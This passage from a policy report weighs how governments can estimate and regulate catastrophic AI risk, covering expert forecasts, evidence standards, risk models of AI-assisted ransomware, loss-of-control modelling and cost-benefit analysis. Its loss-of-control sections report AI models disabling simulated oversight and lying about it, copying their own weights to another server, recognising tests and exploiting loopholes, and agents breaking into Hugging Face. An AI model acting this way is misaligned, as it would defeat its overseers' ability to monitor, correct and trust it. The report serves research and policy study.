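Narayanan and Kapoor support policies that suit a wide range of risk estimates and would help on balance even if the risk were negligible. Better software security and stricter checks by companies that sell biological materials seem to fit, because hackers and pathogens are dangerous even without AI. The two oppose measures that make sense only if the danger is large and urgent, above all restrictions on AI development, which they believe would make a catastrophe more likely. They also want policymaking to respond faster to new evidence, and see a use for forecasts of nearer events, such as AI's effect on jobs, where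 forecasters can build a track record.

### The reply from regulatory law

Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, objects that the principle about controversial beliefs would rule out much existing law. Governments have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification while the size of each danger was uncertain. He admits that the uncertainty about AI is greater. The examples show that governments can regulate without a precise probability. They are less helpful for judging how seriously to take AI risk, because climate scientists had a physical theory and measured warming, and pandemics had already killed millions of people.

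Tokson also relies on expert opinion, saying that a majority of AI experts see at least a 10% chance of extinction or something equivalent. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, a slim majority did so on only one of the four questions about the worst outcomes. He could have made nearly the same case by saying "a large minority".

Because human extinction from AI has no reference class, Tokson proposes breaking it into parts that do have precedents, estimating the probability of each part and multiplying them. AI already beats people at chess and Go, which gives some indication of whether it could surpass them generally. Existing systems have pursued goals in ways nobody wanted, including one that was meant to sort data quickly and instead deleted all of it. Since humans came to dominate the planet, other species have died out at 100 to 1,000 times the historical rate.

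Like any risk model, this one shows where people disagree but does not bring them much closer to agreeing on a number. One reader might choose 50%, 20% and 5%, for a total risk of 0.5%. Another might choose 90%, 60% and 50%, for a total of 27%, and the history of chess computers and extinct birds does not show which of them is right.

Tokson's most important argument uses maximin, a rule for choosing between policies without estimating probabilities. A government compares the worst outcome of each available policy and picks the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. The rule favors regulation that lowers a real risk of catastrophe, even when officials cannot calculate the costs and benefits. But Tokson applies it only to risks that are more than trivial, and deciding which risks are trivial requires at least a rough probability. Maximin also gives no answer when every option could end in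 the same disaster, as would happen if restricting AI could itself lead to extinction, which Narayanan and Kapoor's position implies. Tokson concedes that regulation would be unjustified if the uncertain benefits of AI outweighed its uncertain harms, so officials would still have to weigh the two.

### An unreliable number is not a small one

Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay in the newsletter AI Snake Oil. One reader, Aryeh Englander, replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is also hard to be confident that restrictions would increase it. He accepted that policies should do some good even if the danger is negligible, but asked why they should not also have to do good if the danger is high.

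Narayanan and Kapoor give good reasons to distrust a 10% estimate of the risk, but those reasons apply equally to an estimate of 0.001%. Unreliable estimates do not show that the risk is small. Even a 0.1% chance of extinction means 8 million expected deaths in a population of 8 billion. Anyone who ignores the risk, including a government that does nothing, is therefore assuming that it is very small, and that assumption needs evidence too.

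Lohn, whose CSET brief compared AI risk to a die with hidden sides, proposes a way for experts to show how much of their estimate reflects ignorance. An expert divides 100% among certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. Someone who gives a 25% probability of extinction might be 25% certain that it will happen and 75% certain that it won't, or 0.1% certain that it will, 0.3% certain that it won't, and ignorant about the remaining 99.6%. The ratio is one to three in both cases, but the second expert has almost no evidence either way. Lohn recommends that policymakers ask separately how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. A minister could use the answers to judge how much further research might help, but not to decide how cautious to be in the meantime.

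A commenter on the essay argued that officials judging a rule need to know how much it would change the risk, which P(doom) does not measure. Nobody can say what the risk would be without any safety work, because companies make their systems controllable partly to sell them. Some forecasters also lower their estimates because they expect officials to respond, as three participants did in the 2023 project that paired sceptics with people worried about AI. It would be circular to cite those lower estimates as a reason for policymakers to ignore the risk.

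Some policies require more reliable risk estimates than others. A ban on frontier AI development would sacrifice large benefits, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a guess is a poor basis for one. A requirement to report serious accidents would sacrifice much less and could be worthwhile whether the risk of catastrophe is 0.1% or 10%.

### A scientific review with no headline probability

The *International AI Safety Report* is the main attempt to inform governments about these risks without putting a single number on them. Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England commissioned it, and the first full edition appeared in January 2025. According to Bengio and colleagues, 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser for the second edition, which appeared in February 2026. The United States, where most leading models come from, was not among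 the 29. Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, provided the secretariat.

More than 30 people wrote the second edition under Bengio's leadership. They had full control of the text and made no policy recommendations. Kapoor was one of the writers and Narayanan a senior adviser, alongside Hinton and Russell, who are far more worried about extinction. The UN has since set up a scientific panel with a broader remit, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) dates the panel's preliminary report to 1 July 2026.

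Bengio and colleagues grade evidence in words, calling it robust for harms from AI-generated media and for weaknesses in cybersecurity. For dangers that depend on future AI abilities, they rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Most of their chapters on risk list what researchers still don't know. They also try to separate AI's contribution from other causes. They conclude that AI has very likely contributed to the rise in phishing and deepfakes, but that its part in the growing theft of data and passwords seems limited.

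Their chapter on loss of control describes a risk whose likelihood is uncertain and whose harm could be extreme. In laboratory tests, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" switched off simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. Researchers gave one model what they said were its own code and weights, and it copied them to a new server. But models could not reliably complete some steps they would need to keep running on their own, such as passing the identity checks for renting computers. The chapter reports that some experts find extinction plausible and others do not, and gives no figure for either group.

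The treatment of biological weapons is similar. One model outperformed 94% of experts at solving problems with virology laboratory procedures, but that is not enough to estimate how many more attacks to expect, because an attacker also needs equipment, materials and practical skill. The most direct test would compare novices working on a weapon with and without AI. Running this test could break national security laws or weapons treaties, so researchers use harmless substitute tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria.

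The second edition includes forecasts of what AI will be able to do, which the Forecasting Research Institute helped to produce. It also sets out four scenarios for progress up to 2030, from stagnation to rapid acceleration. It forecasts milestones but not extinction, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor recommended. But this leaves a finance minister who is dividing money between AI safety and pandemic preparedness without a probability of AI catastrophe to compare with that of a pandemic. One minister could read the chapter on loss of control and conclude that the risk is 0.01%, and another could conclude that it is 10%, without either misreading it.

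### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call the choice between acting early on weak evidence and waiting while people remain exposed an "evidence dilemma". Their own work soon became an example. They used research published before December 2025 and noted that nobody had reported a general-purpose AI system carrying out a complete cyberattack in the real world. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

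Rules can go out of date just as quickly. Some governments decide which models to regulate by how much computing power developers use to train them. Developers then found they could also improve a model by giving it more computing power while it works on an answer, so the amount used in training has become a less reliable measure of ability. A legislature that wrote a training threshold into law before this change may need years to amend it.

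Another drawback of waiting is that the evidence may not improve, so a government could wait five years and learn little more than it knows now. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and find loopholes in the tests. Companies also often don't disclose what went wrong during development.

The two possible mistakes also differ in how easily people can correct them, since a legislature can repeal a bad law, though with some losses, while extinction is permanent. This favours early action against irreversible harms, provided that the rule would reduce them. A rule that drove development into secrecy, for example, would leave people no safer.

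AI companies have already faced a small version of this choice. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic did so with Claude Opus 4 although its tests had not definitely shown that the model had crossed the company's threshold. None of the companies based the decision on a probability of attack. But filters on dangerous questions cost a company much less than withholding a model, and it would probably want stronger evidence before withholding one.

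### How much evidence a law needs

The argument about evidence became prominent in 2024 during the debate over SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety requirements on frontier AI developers. Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, reported that academics, executives and politicians were suddenly calling for "evidence-based policy", often implying that the bill was not based on evidence. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, saying that regulation had to be based on "empirical evidence and science".

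Shortly before the veto, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) proposed in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that "highly committal" policies should meet a "high evidentiary standard". The 17 signatories, who included Narayanan, wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. They also proposed a blueprint that would set out in advance how to respond to possible discoveries. People who disagree about whether AI will enable large cyberattacks, for example, could still agree on what to do if it does.

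*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) objects that a high standard of evidence favours delay, partly because companies control much of the evidence. For example, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in February 2023, the company fixed it but never publicly explained the causes. Companies can also gain influence over a regulator through the volume and complexity of what they submit, a problem discussed in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) as "information capture".

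Casper and colleagues point to a long history of industries using calls for more research to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". They also found that five of the 17 people behind the 2024 proposal, including a vice-president at Meta, had ties to AI businesses that it did not disclose. A later note acknowledged unlisted affiliations but did not name them.

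These ties are a reason to read the proposal carefully, but they do not refute it. The comparison with tobacco is also imperfect. AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen*, which largely shares Casper and colleagues' concern, notes that some AI leaders publicize the dangers of their own products, though perhaps to present themselves as the only people able to manage them. Tobacco regulators also had data on deaths from smoking, and no such data exist yet for an AI catastrophe.

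Casper and colleagues' most useful point is the distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, and process rules, which govern how they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement for nutrition labels is a process rule. Not knowing how serious a danger is can be a fair reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to require labels sooner, because labels supply the missing information. Given this distinction, policymakers can set a high standard for "highly committal" policies and still adopt early rules on testing and disclosure.

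By July 2025, all 17 of the 2024 signatories were arguing that governments should use policy to generate evidence faster. They supported testing before release, monitoring after release and more public disclosure, and acknowledged that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had exploited scientific uncertainty. Five of them had also worked on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2025). Most of the remaining dispute is about substantive rules and how strong the evidence must be before a government forbids something.

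Process rules also have costs. Casper and colleagues call the harm from occasionally making the wrong company register a model "practically negligible" beside the risks of AI, but they estimate neither. They expect most of their proposals to be cheap because leading developers have already promised to do similar things. Low costs are plausible for large companies but less certain for a smaller one included by a badly chosen threshold.

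### Rules that would produce evidence

Independent tests before release are most useful when the result would change minds on both sides. The 2023 project identified one such test, which checks whether a model can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. A law requiring developers to allow this test and publish the result would produce evidence that both the sceptics and the worried experts in the project had already agreed to accept.

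Incident reports would show how agents behave in ordinary use, which matters more as models get better at recognising tests. Regulators would also need to know how many agents were running and for how long. If serious incidents doubled while use grew tenfold, agents would have become safer per hour of work even though the number of incidents had risen. Reports of near misses would help too, since failures that people catch in time are likely to be far more common than disasters.

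Requiring companies to document risks would counter their incentive to leave them unrecorded. Lawyers advise companies against putting dangers in writing because an opponent could use the documents in court, so an engineer who notices a hazard may have good reason not to report it in writing. Casper and colleagues want developers to record their risk assessments, show them to regulators in full and publish redacted versions. Their 15 proposals also include protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025, they judged that the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15 and the United States one.

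Outside researchers also need protection. They can only find out whether criminals could get around a model's safeguards by trying it themselves, which usually breaks the developer's terms of service and can lead to a ban or a lawsuit. In May 2024, 350 researchers and advocates called for a legal safe harbour for people who do this work in good faith and report their findings responsibly. Governments could also authorise secure trials that compare novices with and without AI on tasks that more closely resemble making a biological weapon. If AI made little difference, officials could relax some safeguards. If it made a large difference, they would have much better grounds for strengthening them.

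## Models that calculate the risk of AI harm

Nuclear and aircraft engineers routinely calculate the chance of accidents that have rarely or never happened. Their method, probabilistic risk assessment, breaks an accident down into smaller failures, puts a probability on each and combines them. In December 2025 researchers published one of the first detailed attempts to do something similar for AI, a set of models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. For one type of attack, their estimates of yearly damage with 2025 AI range from about $9 million to $1.75 billion.

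### Reactors and airliners

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 22 experts, traces the method to a 1975 reactor safety study published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). That was the first large study to use two kinds of diagram, event trees and fault trees, to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure in a complex machine.

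An event tree starts with one thing going wrong and follows what could happen next. Suppose, using invented figures, a reactor's cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, the emergency pumps then fail one time in 100, and the operators fail to find another way of cooling the core one time in 10. The core melts only if all three happen, so the probability is 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/10, or one in a million per year.

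A fault tree works backwards from a failure to its possible causes, and could produce the figure for the pumps. If the reactor has two pumps and each fails one time in 20, both fail by chance one time in 400. Both also stop if their shared power supply fails, which happens three times in 400. Adding the two probabilities gives four in 400, or one in 100. Three-quarters of the risk comes from the power supply, so a third pump would help much less than a second supply.

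Regulators compare results like these with numerical targets. A policy paper from the US nuclear regulator, NRC (1997), gives a figure of a one in 10,000 chance of serious core damage per reactor per year. If 100 reactors only just met that target, serious core damage would occur about once a century. Under NRC policy, officials use the safety goals as general guidance, not to decide whether a particular plant gets a licence.

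The standard for airliners is stricter. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires any failure that would cause a catastrophe to be "extremely improbable", which *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* (2024) defines as a failure that nobody expects during the total working life of all aircraft of a given type. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) puts this at less than one per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flying. A related rule, reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, adds that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely.

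Engineers can work with such small numbers because they have data on the parts. Many pumps, valves and switches run for years, so manufacturers know roughly how often they fail. A reactor or an aircraft also keeps nearly the same design for decades, and its operators report faults. Nobody tests a new airliner for a billion hours, but engineers can calculate that two independent systems that each fail once in 32,000 hours will fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours.

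A language model has no parts that can be tested separately. Nobody can, for example, remove the part that makes it refuse dangerous requests and measure how often it fails. Jackson and colleagues point out that the classical method assumes engineers can list the possible failures in advance, whereas people use general-purpose AI for almost anything, and its errors can look like correct answers. Each new model also changes the probabilities. Incident records help less than in aviation because they rarely show how much AI contributed. As criminals come to use AI routinely, researchers will also find it harder to observe attacks made without it.

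### A ransomware gang with and without AI

Cybercrime is one of the few areas where researchers have both a detailed list of the steps in an attack and years of records. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine types of attack, from amateur email fraud to espionage by states. The project came from SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management. The paper's fully documented example is a ransomware scenario in which gangs of about ten skilled criminals break into small companies, steal their files, lock the originals and demand payment.

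The model multiplies the number of gangs by the number of attacks each gang attempts in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the cost of each successful attack. Murray and colleagues began with a baseline in which criminals get no useful help from AI. They assumed 10 gangs, each making 200 attempts a year.

To estimate the attack's chance of success, they split it into stages using a public catalogue of hackers' methods. They treated the preparation as certain to succeed and gave each of the nine remaining stages a probability between 50% and 90%. An attacker has to get through all nine, so the overall chance of success is the product of these probabilities, 6.4%.

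A successful attack costs the victim about $650,000 in repairs and lost business. About 30% of victims also pay a ransom, which averages $550,000, so ransoms add an average of $165,000 per attack. The total rounds to $0.8 million, so the baseline is 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or $102 million a year.

The figure of 200 attempts is one of the weakest in the model. Criminals do not publish their failures, so the number has to be estimated, and three rough methods gave 150, 350 and 400. Murray and colleagues chose 200, with a plausible range from 75 to 500. To check whether the model's ransoms were realistic, they scaled them up to everyone they thought was in this line of work. The total was about $600 million a year, fairly close to the $813 million that victims worldwide reportedly paid in 2024. This is somewhat reassuring, but ransoms make up only a fifth of the harm in the model. The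 baseline also implies about 1.3 successful attacks per gang member per year, while the court cases and other records they cite suggest three or four.

Murray and colleagues then estimated uplift, the increase in risk that comes from AI, using two sets of test problems for AI systems. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws. They ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked experts how each quantity in the model would change if criminals had an AI that could solve a given task and all the easier ones.

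Murray and colleagues put these questions to cybersecurity specialists in a Delphi study, in which people give estimates, discuss their differences and then answer again. They approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to supply about 50 estimates, with a best guess and a range for each. This took so much work that the human experts covered only the ransomware scenario. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five different cybersecurity experts. They also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware scenario for comparison.

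A Monte Carlo simulation then combined the estimates. It picked an expert at random, drew a value for each quantity from that expert's range, multiplied the values and repeated the process 100,000 times. With the best AI of October 2025, the simulated experts' most common result was $103 million a year. One result in 20 was below $8.8 million, and one in 20 was above $1.75 billion. For an AI able to solve every task in both sets, the most common result was $196 million, and the range was $30 million to $2.9 billion.

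The $103 million and the baseline of $102 million are calculated differently, so their closeness doesn't show that AI makes no difference. The baseline is the product of the most likely values, while the $103 million is the peak of a distribution whose average is pulled far upwards by a few very high results. The table makes a fairer comparison by multiplying the most likely values in all three cases.

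| Most likely value | No AI | Best AI of October 2025 | AI that solves every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Cost per success | $0.8m | $0.9m | $0.95m |
| Product | $102m | about $260m | about $590m |

On this rough measure, the AI of 2025 multiplies the harm by two and a half, because several modest increases compound. Murray and colleagues warn that multiplying most likely values is statistically unsound, so they compare averages from the simulations instead. By that method, AI raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The middle column is now more than a year old, and the right-hand column may be closer to what AI can do today, judging by the 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

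### Errors in the ransomware model

Human and simulated experts' estimates of the chance of success at each stage differed by only 6% on average. But for quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of gangs, the simulated experts' answers were up to 70% lower. As a result, the overall increase in risk was much larger when calculated from the human experts' estimates, in some comparisons more than ten times as large. The dollar figures for AI-assisted attacks may therefore be far too low, unless the nine human experts were too pessimistic.

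The specialists made mistakes too. One apparently overlooked the baseline and gave an estimate a third as large, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. With only nine people, errors like these can shift the result noticeably.

In two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the AI of 2025 seemed to reduce the harm. The reason given in the simulated experts' answers was that unreliable tools would hinder skilled attackers, which is possible. But their ranges were also narrower than the baseline's and left out the very high values that raise an average, so at least some of the apparent reduction comes from the method.

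The model may overstate the harm because it leaves out any improvement in companies' defences and assumes that criminals can use AI without safeguards. It may also understate the harm because it leaves out entirely new kinds of attack and has no separate estimate for rare attacks with enormous costs. Some of its links to test scores are weak. For example, it bases the size of ransoms on how well AI solves a set of tasks that includes code-breaking puzzles, because there was no better measure.

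Murray and colleagues advise against using the models' exact figures for decisions. They think the models are more useful for comparisons, such as finding the stages of an attack where AI helps most and where defenders should spend more. The ransomware example is also of little use for judging catastrophic risk, because its baseline is the sum of about 128 successful attacks costing $0.8 million each rather than a single disaster.

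### How one uncertain step moves the result

A model of catastrophic risk usually includes at least one step for which there is no data. Suppose there is a 50% chance each year that some group tries to use AI for an attack meant to kill thousands of people. The group has a 20% chance of getting past the AI's safeguards, a 2% chance of then obtaining what it needs, and a 10% chance that the attack works. The chance of a successful attack is therefore 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.02 × 0.1, or one in 5,000 a year. If a successful attack kills 10,000 people, the expected toll is two deaths a year.

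Suppose the 2% was a guess and the true figure is 20%. The probability rises to one in 500 and the expected toll to 20 deaths a year. If the true figure is 0.2%, the expected toll falls to 0.2 deaths a year. The expected toll therefore varies a hundredfold even though the other three numbers stay the same, and measuring those three more accurately would not narrow the range. If 0.2%, 2% and 20% are equally likely, the mean toll is 7.4 deaths a year, nearly four times the toll at 2%.

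Multiplying the probabilities also gives the wrong answer when the steps depend on each other. Suppose the 2% and the 10% are averages over many groups, but only one group in ten has the necessary skill. Skilled groups obtain what they need 20% of the time and then always succeed, while the others always fail at both steps. The averages are still 2% and 10%, and their product is 0.2%, but the true chance of passing both steps is a tenth of 20%, or 2%, which is ten times as high.

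Jackson and colleagues think this problem is likely to be common with AI, because a model that is good at one stage of an attack is often good at the others. But most current risk models treat the steps as independent. Modelling the links takes a lot of work, since ten quantities form 45 pairs and each link adds another number to estimate.

### Harms nobody has thought of

A model can only include events that someone has imagined. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) regard this as the central weakness of AI risk analysis. They sort events into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that "God alone knows". Events in the last group get no probability, so a calculation treats them as impossible.

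Medicine and climate science have less of this problem. When regulators review a new drug, they may not know how often it will damage the liver, but doctors know what liver damage looks like, how to test for it and what it costs. Climate researchers can measure temperature and sea level. With AI, analysts may not know what to count. Carpenter and colleagues also warn of the "Lucretius problem", assuming that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen.

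In one proposed procedure, an agency writes a detailed scenario of a possible catastrophe, including who does what and where someone could have stopped it. A separate group of insurance underwriters then estimates how likely the event is over a given period and how much it would cost. The agency adds these figures to its overall estimate, publishes both, then repeats the process with another scenario. The underwriters also monitor real events and update their estimates as they learn more.

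In the simplest version of their mathematics, the total loss up to time *t* is *X*(*t*) = *Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*ₙ, where *n* is the number of catastrophes so far and each *Z* is the cost of one. The expected loss per year is the yearly rate of catastrophes multiplied by their average cost. Suppose that, based on past events, analysts expect one $10 billion loss every ten years, or $1 billion a year. If underwriters give a new scenario a yearly chance of one in 200 and a cost of $400 billion, it adds $2 billion a year, for a total of $3 billion. An estimate based only on past events would leave out two-thirds of that total.

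The procedure can also calm exaggerated fears. A vague warning that AI could destroy the power grid is hard to assess, but an underwriter can examine a step-by-step account and find any step that is very unlikely to work. Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and underwriters to remain independent of each other, so that the people who invent a story don't also decide how seriously to take it.

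Their precedent is a US government programme for terrorism insurance. It asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive material through Atlanta, specifying the street corner and wind direction. But the programme asked mainly about losses, which insurers can estimate from the buildings and workers they cover. They have no comparable records for estimating how likely the attack is. For an AI catastrophe, the underwriters' probabilities would be personal judgments, like those in the forecasting tournaments. The procedure would still make the list of dangers longer and more specific, though its proponents accept that people will fail to imagine some events.

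### Proposals for numerical limits

If a risk model can estimate the risk of AI harm, a regulator can set a limit on that risk. Companies' own safety frameworks mostly use capability thresholds, which do not measure expected harm. Murray and colleagues want their methodology to support statements of the form "if a model scores above X on this test, we can be 90% confident that the expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion". A regulator could compare that damage estimate with a risk threshold.

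Jackson and colleagues describe two alternatives. The first, which some of them developed earlier, uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked factors in which the probability of each depends on the factors that lead to it. The network includes defences as well as attacks, and crossing a set probability would trigger a response such as an audit or a pause in deployment. The second sorts risks into broad probability bands, so analysts do not have to choose between, say, 2% and 3%.

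A risk limit has to specify whether it applies to each model or to all models together. If 50 models each reach a limit of a one-in-100,000 chance of disaster a year, the combined risk is about one in 2,000 a year. The same issue complicates comparisons with other industries. TechTarget reports that in a survey led by MIT researchers, 272 AI experts thought 18 of 24 types of AI risk had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable harm.

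A 10% risk over five years is about 2% a year, some 200 times the nuclear target for core damage. But the nuclear target applies to one reactor, while the experts were judging all AI systems together. If 100 reactors each just met the target, their combined risk would be about 1% a year. Most core damage accidents would also do far less harm than the survey's definition requires. The experts' figures are still alarming, but they are judgments about broad categories, not the result of a calculation like the one for a reactor.

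A limit also needs a rule about uncertainty. Suppose a regulator allowed up to $1 billion a year in expected damage from the ransomware scenario. The AI of 2025 would pass if the regulator used the most common result, $103 million, but would fail if the regulator required 95% confidence, because more than one result in 20 is above the limit. Nuclear regulators have not fully settled this question either. In 1997 NRC staff noted that in practice they had not attached numerical confidence levels to their safety goals.

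The main objection to numerical limits is that precise figures may mislead. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop worried that a very detailed model could create "a false sense of accuracy" when small changes in its assumptions produce large changes in the result. Many models also cover only a few scenarios, so they give a minimum for the total risk, while a safety limit requires a maximum. No one can check the models against past catastrophes, as insurers check a flood model against past floods. Using AI systems as simulated experts is another problem, because the technology being assessed helps produce the assessment.

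Murray and colleagues reply that vague words are worse. If experts say that AI will raise damage "significantly", nobody can prove them wrong, but if a model predicts a tenfold rise and damage stays flat, researchers can look for the mistake. This is a good argument for publishing the calculations, but a weaker one for banning a product because its estimated risk is slightly over a limit.

A model may be accurate enough to compare safeguards even if it is too inaccurate for a pass-or-fail test. Jackson and colleagues suggest running several models with different assumptions, as weather forecasters do. The models might give different totals for the damage but all show that one safeguard reduces it more than another, and a regulator could act on that result. The FAA reduces its reliance on a single figure in another way, by combining its numerical target with its rule that no single failure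 may cause a catastrophe. An AI regulator could likewise forbid some situations outright, such as letting one system both write and approve changes to its own safeguards, and estimate probabilities for the rest.

### Why loss of control is harder to model

Misuse of AI adds to crimes that people already commit, so researchers can count past attacks, estimate how many people attempt them and ask how much AI would help. One team that Murray and colleagues describe drew on more than 12,000 real incidents of people using AI in cyberattacks. Data on biological weapons are scarce, but even there the lack of recent attacks puts an upper limit on their frequency.

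Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, argue that for loss of control "every stage of this pipeline breaks down". Researchers have not agreed on the steps that would lead to it, no catastrophic case has occurred, and tests of whether models tend to resist control are too immature to supply reliable numbers. Fault trees and event trees also assume an identifiable failure or starting event, but people could lose control gradually as staff approve more and more of an AI's work without checking it.

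Their view conflicts with SaferAI's hope that its methodology will eventually cover loss of control. SaferAI has so far tested it only on cyberattacks. Jakub Kryś, one of the four people who wrote the more pessimistic paper, also worked on SaferAI's cyber models. The four chose methods for finding weaknesses in an organisation without calculating a probability. They applied these methods to an imaginary AI company that uses AI agents to write its own code, and based the company's safeguards mainly on what real developers have published.

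Carlucci and colleagues found about 50 gaps or inconsistencies. Monitoring could take 30 minutes to catch an agent that acts much faster. The public documents named someone who could expand an AI's deployment, but nobody who could scale it back. Companies may have such a person without saying so, and the researchers present their results as questions for developers to answer. Developers can fix gaps like these without knowing the probability of disaster, for example by giving a named manager the power to stop an agent.

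The incidents of summer 2026 have provided some of the missing data. Regular incident reports would let researchers estimate how often an agent leaves its test environment, an early step towards loss of control. Researchers would still have to guess the odds of the later steps, in which an AI keeps its access after people notice and prevents them from regaining control.

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (November 2026) proposes a score for how prone a model is to loss of control and tests whether the score predicts what the model does in contained simulations. The simulations cover four kinds of behaviour: changing its own abilities without permission, sabotaging rival agents, pursuing hidden goals, and cooperating with other AI systems to get round restrictions. If the score works, developers could use it to decide which models need closer supervision.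 To turn it into a yearly probability of real harm, they would also need to know how often models in ordinary use get similar opportunities, and whether models behave the same way when they do not suspect a test.

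## Cost-benefit tests for rules against AI catastrophe

A risk model can estimate the harm to expect from AI, but a regulator still has to decide whether a rule against that harm is worth its cost. US federal agencies face this question whenever they issue a major rule and usually answer it in dollars, but they have rarely done so for catastrophes. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, noted that no public federal assessment had tried to value the regulation of dangerous AI. The arithmetic is simple, but the same rule can pass the test easily or fail it badly depending on how large a disaster the analyst assumes.

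### How an agency justifies a rule

An agency can act only where Congress has given it authority. It drafts a rule, estimates the costs and benefits, and sends the draft and the estimates to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews them and may ask for changes. The agency then publishes the proposal, takes public comments and issues a final version, which opponents can challenge in court. For an AI rule, the benefits are the harms it prevents. The costs include companies' spending on compliance and any useful AI that reaches the public late or not at all.

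This review mainly restrains regulation, which Livermore traces to a caricature of agencies as regulating too much because officials want bigger budgets and more power. If that theory were right, agencies would propose every worthwhile rule along with many bad ones, and reviewers would only need to remove the bad ones. But agency heads do not earn more when their budgets grow, and many dislike the controversy that new rules bring. An agency that acts must also collect evidence, answer comments and defend itself in court, while one that does nothing faces almost no legal scrutiny.

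This problem is worse for catastrophic risks than for ordinary ones. The Environmental Protection Agency took the lead on climate change, but when Livermore wrote in 2022, no agency had a similar role for advanced AI. Politicians also have little reason to fill the gap, because most of the people a global catastrophe would kill cannot vote in US elections, and voters tend to care more about jobs and crime. Livermore adds that people reason poorly about unlikely events. Before Covid-19, for example, no agency had clear responsibility for preparing for a severe pandemic, even though public health experts knew one was possible and had seen near misses with earlier coronaviruses.

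OIRA has sometimes taken the initiative. Under George W. Bush it sent agencies "prompt letters" urging them to take up actions that seemed worth their cost, and under Barack Obama it had them search their existing rules for savings. Livermore's proposed search for neglected catastrophic risks would work similarly. Each agency would list the risks within its area, and a working group would recommend rules or new laws within 300 days.

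### Circular A-4 and the discount rate

Circular A-4 is the White House's guidance to agencies on cost-benefit analysis. One of its most important numbers for catastrophic risk is the discount rate, the percentage by which a benefit loses value for each year of delay. In an extreme example from Livermore, preventing a trillion-dollar disaster 500 years from now is worth about $25 today at a rate of 5% a year. At 2%, it would be worth about $50 million.

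In 2022 Phillips-Robins proposed adding explicit guidance on catastrophic and existential risks to the circular. Agencies would quantify such risks where they could, explain their reasoning in words, and pay attention to "fat tails", meaning extreme outcomes that are more likely than they would be under a normal bell curve. The Biden administration published a general revision of the circular in November 2023, which lowered the standard discount rate to 2%. On 31 January 2025 President Trump ordered the White House budget office to revoke that revision and reinstate the 2003 version, under which agencies normally use discount rates of both 3% and 7%.

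The change matters most to people who expect a catastrophe late in the century. At a 7% discount rate, preventing a death in 2100 counts for less than a hundredth of preventing one today, compared with almost a quarter at 2%. People who expect a catastrophe within three years have much less reason to care which version applies.

Under the 2003 text, an agency should also present a formal quantitative analysis of the main uncertainties when a rule's effects exceed $1 billion a year. A large AI rule would probably meet that threshold. For a rule against AI catastrophe, the agency would have to defend a range of probabilities that experts have failed to agree on.

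### A $10 billion rule and six disasters

An agency can avoid some of this difficulty with break-even analysis, which works backwards from a rule's cost. Suppose a rule on frontier AI costs $10 billion a year and the value of a statistical life is $13 million. The Department of Transportation's main figure for that value was $11.8 million for 2021, but agencies raise such figures as prices and incomes grow.

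If an AI catastrophe killed all 340 million Americans, the loss at $13 million per life would be about $4,420 trillion. That is 442,000 times the rule's $10 billion cost, so the rule breaks even if it lowers the yearly chance of that catastrophe by 1 in 442,000. Using the 2021 figure changes this only slightly, to about 1 in 400,000.

A loss of $4,420 trillion is more than a hundred times what the United States produces in a year, and nobody could pay it, but the rule costs each American about $29 a year. It reduces each person's risk of death by 1 in 442,000. Agencies base the value of a statistical life on what people will pay for small reductions in risk, using evidence such as the extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs.

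The next table keeps the cost and the value of a life the same and changes only the size of the disaster.

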